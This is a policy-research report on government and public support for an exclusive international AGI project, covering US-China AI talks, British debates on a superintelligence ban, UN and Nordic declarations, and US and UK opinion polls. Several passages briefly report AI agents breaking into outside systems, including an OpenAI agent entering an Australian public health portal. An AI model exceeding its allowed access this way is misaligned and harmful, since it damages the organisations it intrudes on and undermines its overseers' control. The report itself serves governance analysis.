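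Chinese company leaders are also moving towards the step that worries the essay's author. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that repeatedly improves itself "a very plain idea". A red line against an intelligence explosion would probably restrict this work, so the government would soon have to decide how to apply its journal's warning.

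### Chinese scientists and scholars

The closest thing to Chinese support for a joint project is Yi Zeng's signature, as an individual, on the October 2023 letter supporting an AI treaty. The letter did not propose a monopoly.

Other leading scientists have supported limits on AI without calling for a single international project to build it. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, met Western colleagues in Beijing. The group proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and called on governments to register large training runs. Registration would let companies continue these runs, though it would also make a later ban easier to enforce.

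Governance scholars have mostly discussed rules and diplomacy. Liang Zheng, who directs Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said that governance was not keeping pace with technology and that capability gaps between countries were widening, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*. These concerns could support a consortium that shares its products, but they could equally support helping poorer countries build AI themselves.

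In Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), analysts hoped the leaders would get past a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. After the summit, Fudan analysts called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". They were assessing talks between two powers that each keep their own AI industry. Tsinghua University's *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary from July 2026, is closer to the government's line. It praises China for balancing innovation, security and development instead of treating governance purely as risk control.

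### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Before Trump returned to office, the US and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A Turning Point for Chinese and American AI?"). Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

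The two governments added detail about their dialogue at the White House on 24 September, two days after Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the fact sheet does not define an incident. They might agree that an American model breaking into a Chinese hospital's computers counts, but they might disagree about a failed test inside a laboratory. A rival would learn most about how dangerous a new model is from that kind of failure.

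CCTV called the channel an important breakthrough and compared it with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. But Yang wrote that, by several accounts, it amounted for now to an open line between the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts behind it. Yang also doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons, which belong to a handful of states and are kept in known places. The channel lets officials warn each other after something has gone wrong, but it gives neither side the right to inspect anything.

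According to the Chinese account of the September talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi asked both countries to play to their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also wanted them to jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Under this approach, the two countries would still develop AI separately. On the American side, Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

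Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports, but gave no details. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later neither government had explained how that would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

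China's written account contains neither promise. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Yang and Wang (2026) include only one sentence on AI from Xi, who calls for more communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. They report that Trump wanted closer cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The White House had said in September that both leaders agreed to use that term, but the Chinese account uses it only when describing Trump's remarks and uses "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

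| Subject | Where it appears | What it commits the two countries to |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September 2026 | White House fact sheet; Chinese state media | Exchanging views |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | White House fact sheet; Chinese state media | Communicating about incidents that nobody has defined |
| Action plan for relations, November 2026 | Chinese account of the talks | Writing a plan for the whole relationship, with no stated measures on AI |
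| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's spoken remarks | Unknown |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | A principle, with no published method |

Officials may still be negotiating the guardrails, so the missing text doesn't prove that they have no content. Trump's phrase could cover anything from a shared list of dangerous uses to tests before a model's release. It is very unlikely to mean a ban on frontier training, because Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump again rejected global regulation of AI around the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

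The two governments would have to agree on what is dangerous, let inspectors into each other's data centres, stop their own companies and then share their most valuable research before these talks could lead to a joint laboratory. They have not finished agreeing on what is dangerous. They also still disagree about American controls on AI chips, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States is using those controls against China, which would have to be its main partner in a consortium.

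Qing's essay suggests that China might prefer to build trust by starting with subjects that are not politically sensitive, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and taking on harder ones later. Qing writes that distrust between the major powers is already blocking progress in areas such as military AI and joint risk assessment. A joint AGI project would require far more trust than joint risk assessment does.

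## Other governments and the United Nations

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so they would give up little by joining an exclusive project and could gain a share of its products. Britain, France and Canada would give up more, because they host Google DeepMind, Mistral and Cohere, but they too are far behind the United States and China in computing power. These governments would be the most likely to ask for a single international project, if any did.

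### Britain's campaign for a ban

By January 2026, more than 100 British legislators from several parties had backed a campaign by ControlAI, Miotti's non-profit. They signed a short statement warning that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asking the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Both legislators who want licences and safety tests and those who want a ban could sign this statement.

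ControlAI's own proposals go further. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that they include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licences for advanced AI (Hansard, 2026). He did not list an international laboratory, although ControlAI had included one in *A Narrow Path*.

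Clement-Jones was speaking on 29 January 2026 in a debate on whether ministers would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who asked for the debate, pointed out that countries had agreed a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and a chemical weapons convention in the 1990s, when tensions were at least as high as now. He also mentioned a British committee on embryo research that proposed a 14-day limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, which shows that legislators can set a limit well before the technology reaches it.

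About half of the ten members who spoke before the minister favoured a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would probably obstruct it while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a government consultation on whether to compel companies to open their models for testing.

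Lord Markham, another Conservative, argued that superintelligence would take fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be easier to hide. He feared that a moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda went ahead. Al-Qaeda could not train a frontier model today, since it would need data centres full of advanced chips, but the worry becomes more serious as training gets cheaper. Markham also objected to a "one-sided moratorium", but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham wanted developers to look for a reliable kill switch and, if they found one, to offer it to the whole world.

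Nobody in the debate suggested that an international body should build superintelligence. Hunt and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, both cited Hassabis's remark at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone else joined. Neither mentioned the CERN-like international project he described in the same answer. They may not have known about it, or may have thought it would distract from the case for stopping.

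### What British ministers replied

Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered Hunt, did not take up the moratorium. She argued that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI, and pointed to more than £500 million of public investment in the sector and to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported this as a dismissal of Hunt's request. A former Defence Secretary later argued in a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, that Britain's sovereignty over AI depends on prohibiting superintelligence.

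On 3 February 2026, five days after Hunt's debate, a government spokesman, Lord Leong, told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 and that this would greatly affect the economy and national security (Hansard). Disbelief in superintelligence therefore does not explain the government's position. Trump's officials, by contrast, have treated the danger as a fixation or a hoax.

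Pressure on ministers grew after AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the minister for AI acknowledged incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. He still wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". Under MAGIC, Britain could develop the most advanced AI only through the consortium.

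The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used a procedure that lets backbenchers make a short case for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, then signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with a "coalition of the willing". The government considered the bill the wrong approach, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

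Signing the September letter is a much stronger commitment than signing ControlAI's earlier statement, because the letter endorses a specific ban. But the letter does not endorse an exclusive project. A law like Sobel's would even stop Britain from hosting an international laboratory that built superintelligence, unless Parliament made an exception.

Another MP, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, also wanted Britain to restrict superintelligence and seek an international agreement. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, expected him to argue for this in the House of Commons on 26 October. The debate seems to have been delayed, since on 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described it as upcoming.

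In September, Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter to Burnham, asked the government in writing what it was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026). Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office that the AI Security Institute shares information with its counterparts abroad and that Britain chairs an international network for testing advanced AI. He mentioned no talks on a treaty, a ban or a joint laboratory.

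Burnham himself went further on 30 November. He told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems could build themselves without human control. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, he promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda and to seek a compact with four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
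- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- developers build AI as a force for good and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, is compatible with an exclusive project. But his guardrails are based on the assumption that several developers will continue their work, and they most closely resemble the functions of an oversight body. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, but none of the guardrails involves a joint laboratory.

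Burnham also had the AI Security Institute publish a letter it had sent him. Its leaders wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems, and that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. If they are right, a rule requiring developers to report incidents could be triggered too late. Burnham accepted much of the assessment of risk behind MAGIC but proposed far milder measures.

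### The European Union's "CERN for AI"

Officials in Brussels use the phrase "CERN for AI" for schemes that give European scientists and companies more computing power. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories and likened the plan to a CERN for AI. She said it would let all of Europe's scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models. Her aim was to increase the number of developers, which a monopoly on AGI development would reduce.

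The Commission launched a smaller scheme in November 2025, a pilot for a virtual institute called RAISE. It pools computing power, data and research funding for scientists who use AI. Hoos and Irgens complain that the Commission's plans fall well short of the original CERN. Neither scheme bars anyone inside or outside Europe from training a model.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer that meets these duties can train as large a model as it likes. MAGIC's compute limit was a tenth as high, and crossing it would have been illegal. If the EU ever joined such a ban, it would already have some experience of measuring training compute.

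### What the UN's advisers concluded in 2024

An advisory body of 39 experts appointed by Guterres examined options for new international institutions for AI. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the experts recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange on technical standards and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. For poorer countries, they recommended a network of training centres and a global fund to help pay for computing power and data.

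The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an international AI agency in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, but did not recommend one at that stage. It wrote that states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. That institution would oversee AI but not build it.

The interim report of the UN's AI advisory body, published in December 2023, raised the possibility of a "distributed" CERN that would link centres in many countries and involve more people in AI research. An exclusive AGI project would keep almost everyone out, so the two ideas have little in common beyond the comparison with CERN.

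The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in 2025, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. By then it was much easier to argue that the risks had become more serious, which was the advisers' condition for a stronger institution.

### The declaration of September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was phoning other leaders about AI by mid-September. He said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) ("AI Warnings Have Made Støre Call Abroad"). On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

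The leaders who signed it want AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control. They ask companies to adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

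Reports differ on how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names, but Stubb and his prime minister both signed for Finland, and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The list therefore covers the Commission and 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, counted 22. The appeal remained open, so another country may have joined before Stanciuc's count. Aguirre was describing the launch and may have counted names rather than countries.

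The United States and China did not sign, and Britain and France had not signed at the time of the launch, so the signatories had little direct power over the companies they were worried about. Some signatories had new reasons to worry. Australia's prime minister signed after an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of the country's public health system in June.

Newspapers and newsletters made the request for an institution sound firmer than it was. Linford (2026), in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*, described a watchdog empowered to verify compliance. The leaders had agreed only to explore an institution that "enables" verification, which might just mean helping states check one another. Stubb went further in his own announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) ("President Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister"), and encouraged UN members to take action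 to create such institutions.

Even Stubb's version lacks the enforcement power that the UN's advisers had mentioned two years earlier. If a company trained a model that crossed a threshold, the new institution would call a meeting, where states could agree to halt the work, ask for more tests or do nothing. The text does not oblige them to halt it. An exclusive project would also need agreed thresholds and verification, so an institution like this could help to prepare for one. It would be equally useful for a prohibition treaty or for supervising companies indefinitely.

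### Guterres and "responsible pacing"

Guterres gave his farewell address to the General Assembly the following day and called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, Aguirre notes. He wanted the leading AI countries to share information on emerging risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Trump spoke later that day and rejected any such scheme.

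Guterres compared AI to nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals accepted that they had to manage a shared threat to their existence. The superpowers each kept their arsenals but agreed to limits and inspections. Taken literally, his comparison implies several AI powers with agreed limits. "Pacing" also suggests that developers would continue their work under a speed limit. Guterres had already welcomed calls in 2023 for a UN entity to oversee AI. By 2026 he was more urgent, but he wanted the same kind of institution.

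Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council on AI on 23 September. All three asked for international cooperation and common testing standards. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's speeches but thought they fell short of practical solutions. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that refused to comply from its market. In 2024 his institute had described a single international facility for frontier training, but he did not raise it again. A country can adopt his measures immediately and on its own, which is a large advantage over a plan that needs the United States and China.

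Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that the countries of the Global South only watched while American companies and the White House designed the rules. This is a little unfair, since Kenya and South Africa had signed the Nordic appeal, but signing gave them no seat in the companies' talks. An exclusive project might give them one, but they would also be asked to give up building frontier AI themselves.

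### Macron's shared open model

Emmanuel Macron made the only proposal of the week for governments to build frontier AI together. The South Korean outlet iNews24's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날* (2026) ("First Day of the UN General Assembly in New York") reports that he asked countries to pool money and computing power and develop a leading open-source model. He said nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, presumably meaning the United States and China.

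| | MAGIC | Macron's shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | One consortium of states | A group of states that choose to join |
| Who may not build | Everyone else, above the compute limit | Nobody |
| Who can obtain the model | The consortium, which decides what to share | Anyone, if the partners release the weights |
| Main danger it addresses | Losing control of AI | Depending on two foreign powers |

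Macron's plan does not count as support for MAGIC, although both would pool public money and scientists for a frontier model. A model that could compete with the leading models of 2026 would far exceed MAGIC's compute limit, so the consortium would have had to stop Macron's partnership from training it.

The plans also rely on opposite ideas about safety. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to keep the most capable models in one guarded building because any copy outside might be dangerous, while Macron wanted many countries to hold copies so that no one could cut them off. His partners could inspect the model and adapt it to their languages and laws. But if they later found that it could help someone make a biological weapon, they could not withdraw it, and users can edit a model's weights to remove its safeguards.

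Macron's plan would add at least one competitor at the frontier. Whether that makes the race worse depends on how strong the competitor is. A partnership two years behind the leaders would put little pressure on OpenAI to cut corners, though it would spread two-year-old abilities to everyone. A partnership that caught up would give American and Chinese developers another reason to hurry. Macron's reasoning is similar to that in a memo published by Uppsala University (2026), from the group that wants mid-sized "bridge powers" to build frontier models together. Researchers wrote the memo, so Macron's speech is better evidence that a government might try this.

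### Paris and the smaller agreements

Macron's government also supports common safety rules. On 9 November, the leaders of France, Britain, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed a declaration in Paris. Nine companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits the signatories to evaluating frontier models in comparable ways, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

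The companies that signed in Paris also promised to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training. Hausenloy and colleagues likewise wanted someone to be able to abort a training run partway through, but the Paris signatories each control their own shutdowns. The signatories also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open models, which is the main weakness of Macron's proposal, while defending the benefits of publishing weights.

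The declaration comes close to an objection to MAGIC when it says that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". The leaders were explaining why everyone has to help manage the risks of AI, and they were probably not thinking about a monopoly on building it. Still, a government that believed this would be uneasy about letting a single body both do the most dangerous research and judge its safety.

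Some pairs of governments have gone a little further towards joint work. In April 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and Stubb agreed to "explore collaboration on frontier AI models", according to the AI Governance Tracker. Any resulting shared model would be a small, non-exclusive project. On 12 November Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing infrastructure, military AI and testing. It creates no legal obligations and does not mention a shared frontier model.

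### Has any government endorsed an exclusive project?

No government appears to have endorsed a single international AGI project by early December 2026. This finding rests on a limited search, mainly of British parliamentary records, the joint declarations of autumn 2026 and news coverage, most of it in English. The search covered EU and Canadian policy documents only lightly and did not include a government-by-government check for statements supporting such a project. A minister somewhere may well have praised the idea in a speech, but a formal endorsement by a major government would be harder to miss, since reporters were comparing national positions on AI closely during the September meetings.

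The lack of endorsements from these governments is surprising, because they have the least to lose. National ambition is the best-documented reason, at least in Britain, where ministers repeatedly say the country must develop advanced AI as well as use it. Macron's plan comes from the same ambition on a larger scale. A country that is behind today may still hope to catch up, and a treaty creating an exclusive project would end that hope.

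American opposition probably matters too. Neville-Jones gave it as her reason for doubting that a moratorium was possible, and a consortium without the United States could not stop the companies it was meant to replace. Governments that rely on American models, chips and military protection have little to gain from publicly demanding something Washington has refused. They risk less by asking for incident reports, which American companies will agree to provide.

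It is also possible that hardly anyone has asked governments to join such a project. ControlAI asks British legislators to support a ban, the Future of Life Institute asks for national licensing, and the companies ask for common standards. As of autumn 2026, their letters proposed several ways to restrain the developers of superintelligence but did not ask governments to help develop it.

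## What opinion polls show

No published poll appears to have asked people about an exclusive international project. Pollsters have asked about parts of the idea, such as whom people would trust to run advanced AI and whether they want to ban superintelligence. Most respondents were American, and their answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

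In the closest large survey, conducted in March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues at RAND asked 2,000 US adults who they would trust most to manage and operate "increasingly capable AI systems." Respondents picked one answer from a list in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. The researchers weighted the results to match the US adult population.

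"None of the above" was the most common answer. Of the respondents who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. Fewer than half of all respondents can have chosen a multinational partnership, because "none of the above" was more popular.

Sargent and colleagues take "none of the above" to mean that respondents had no opinion or preferred not to answer. That is probably right for many of them, since few people have thought about who should run such systems. But someone who trusts nobody with these systems would have given the same answer. A supporter of a prohibition treaty would have too, because the list did not include "nobody should build them".

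A multinational partnership that operates AI is closest to a non-exclusive joint project, since the question included no ban on others building AI. But the match is loose, because a partnership could operate a model that OpenAI had trained, and some respondents may have pictured a group of companies instead of governments. Respondents also chose whom they trusted most, so someone who distrusted every option could still pick the least bad one.

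Many of the same respondents wanted both oversight and American leadership. On a scale from 0 to 10, 78 per cent gave a 6 or higher to the importance of having "a responsible entity" oversee AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities, and 48 per cent gave it a 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent gave a 6 or higher to the importance of the United States leading the world in AI, 37 per cent gave it a 10, and about 15 per cent gave it a score below 5. Because the two groups who chose 6 or higher add up to 150 per cent, at least half of the respondents must have been in both. These people could support a partnership led by the United States, but MAGIC would require giving up the American lead.

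### Concern about safety and worry about China

Sargent and colleagues also examined which attitudes went with which answers. Their statistical model compares each option with "none of the above" while holding the respondent's other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. For a multinational partnership, the model includes this term for monitoring:

ln(P<sub>multinational</sub> / P<sub>none</sub>) = 0.208 × (importance of monitoring) + other terms

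The ratio in brackets is the odds of choosing the partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern for monitoring multiplies those odds by e<sup>0.208</sup>, or about 1.23, so five extra points multiply them by about 2.8. For example, if someone choosing only between these two answers has a one-in-three chance of picking the partnership, an otherwise similar person who rates monitoring five points higher has a chance of about 59 per cent.

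Asked how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, 72 per cent of respondents gave a 6 or higher. Each extra point of concern multiplied the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 1.14, and the odds of choosing private firms by about 1.11, but had no statistically significant effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

People who worry about China are therefore not clearly hostile to a multinational partnership, but they are more drawn to American alternatives. The two coefficients together imply that each extra point of worry lowers the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government by about 17 per cent. Some of that fall could be due to chance, because the paper tests each option only against "none of the above" and not against the other options.

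The question didn't name the partnership's members, so respondents could have pictured countries such as Britain and Japan. An exclusive project would need to include China, which might put off many of the same people. Explaining the technology better may not win them over, because RAND found that people who knew more about AI were no less worried about Chinese leadership and were more likely to think American leadership important.

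### International scientists and international bodies

The Future of Life Institute's survey also found support for an international role. Its polling firm questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description that defined "superhuman AI" as systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

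The survey then asked who should determine "whether and how to develop" advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Even combined with independent scientific organisations, the international ones had the support of only about half of respondents. The 15 per cent of respondents who did worst on a quiz about AI's current abilities put technology companies first.

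Deciding whether anyone may develop a system is a job for an oversight body. Pollsters did not ask whether the international scientists should build the system themselves or whether companies would have to stop.

A much larger survey found little trust in international bodies. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. It found that 20 per cent trusted international bodies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The same share trusted the federal government, while 15 per cent trusted AI companies and 43 per cent trusted independent experts.

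The word "scientific" probably explains part of the difference between the two surveys. Many Americans may associate an "international body" with diplomats and an "international scientific organisation" with experts. Both labels would fit MAGIC, which would employ scientists and answer to governments, so a pollster could raise or lower support for it by choosing between them.

Trust in companies varies even more between surveys. A poll by Fathom, an American AI governance non-profit, found that 61 per cent of people trusted technology companies, about four times the share that trusted AI companies in Anthropic's survey. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71 per cent trusted independent experts. Fathom asked whom people trusted to put guardrails on AI, while Anthropic asked about decisions on AI's development and use. "Technology companies" also include familiar firms that people may like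 for reasons unrelated to AI.

Trust in national governments matters too, because they would negotiate the treaty and appoint the project's board. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds from surveys in more than 30 countries that people's trust in their own government to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. People who distrust their government might want an international body instead, or they might doubt any body that their government helps to run.

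### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

One of the earliest polls on superintelligence took place a month before the MAGIC paper appeared. YouGov surveyed 1,118 US voters between 2 and 6 September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates AI regulation. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63 per cent agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent did not know. The article also describes the question as about "delaying" superintelligence, a much weaker aim.

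In another 2023 survey of Americans, 64 per cent supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, which is roughly what a prohibition treaty would involve.

British results are similar. YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, whose *2025 Poll Results* reports that 60 per cent supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI and 63 per cent supported prohibiting AI that can repeatedly improve itself. More people supported rules that would let developers continue, with 71 per cent in favour of licences and 87 per cent in favour of a safety regime. The poll also found that 73 per cent supported halting the "quick development" of superintelligence, but some of them may only have wanted it to slow down.

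In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30 per cent of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 per cent thought developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. Respondents who opposed ever developing it would reject an exclusive project to build superintelligence. Those who wanted safety and control confirmed first could accept such a project, but could equally accept OpenAI building superintelligence once it had met the same conditions.

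One poll shows how far support for a ban depends on the alternatives. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June. The pollsters offered respondents different pairs of policies. One of the policies was a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
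|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

The ban had 63 per cent support when the alternative was no regulation, the same as prevention had in 2023, but only 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards. Most of its apparent supporters evidently wanted some restraint on AI companies and preferred a milder kind when it was offered.

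This is a problem for an exclusive project, because voters who learn that they can have inspections and keep the AI companies may see no need for a single builder. They might answer differently if they believed standards could not control superintelligence, since 82 per cent in the same poll agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control.

### Inspectors, treaties and American control

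The most careful test of public support for an international inspectorate is a 2024 survey of 3,610 registered US voters by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Respondents read a briefing and arguments from both sides before they answered, and experts on each side of the debate reviewed the material. About two thirds of the sample, chosen at random, answered the questions on large-scale AI.

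These respondents were asked about a proposed treaty with rules ensuring that people could always shut such systems down. An international agency would inspect members' projects, and members would pressure countries that stayed out. According to the questionnaire, the proposal was based partly on OpenAI's 2023 ideas for governing superintelligence and on remarks by António Guterres. It left out OpenAI's other suggestion, a joint government project, so the question measured opinion of an oversight body.

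The Program for Public Consultation (2024) found that 76.6 per cent favoured the United States working with other nations to create the treaty and 22.9 per cent opposed it. Support was 84 per cent among Democrats and 71 per cent among Republicans. Respondents also considered the opposing argument that an international agency with sweeping powers to enter private businesses would violate national sovereignty. 57.9 per cent found it convincing, so at least a third of respondents supported the treaty despite finding the objection convincing.

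The group has also asked about a treaty and an agency to ban weapons that fire without a human decision. Support fell from 81 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of that fall may reflect a different sample, because the 2024 survey covered only registered voters. Large majorities of Americans can therefore support an international ban on one use of AI, but an exclusive project would restrict who can build general-purpose systems, which have many uses that people want.

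Support for international cooperation drops when a question mentions the loss of American control. Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom between 29 January and 4 February 2026. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 47 per cent supported international cooperation, but only 34 per cent did if the United States would have to cede control. When the question mentioned no trade-off, 83 per cent supported slowing AGI development until people understood the risks better.

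Fathom also asked people to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its own approach. Coordination won by 49 per cent to 41, and Republicans were the only group to prefer national control. This result is more favourable to coordination than the 34 per cent, perhaps because people who disliked both options chose the one they disliked less.

The 34 per cent is probably the best available guide, though a rough one, to how Americans would react to MAGIC. Fathom asked about coordinating a slowdown, whereas MAGIC would require the United States to cede far more. On the other hand, Fathom did not mention that the country would get a share of the consortium's products.

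People seem to mind slower progress less than losing control. Vigers and Lall report a 2025 Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, conducted for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness. Eighty per cent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Respondents also preferred developing AI with allies to developing it alone, which is some support for a non-exclusive joint project.

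The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered US voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even when warned that China might take the lead, according to Change Research's Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But the question was about American rules. Someone could accept American laws that slow the country's AI industry and still refuse to let other countries vote on what that industry may build.

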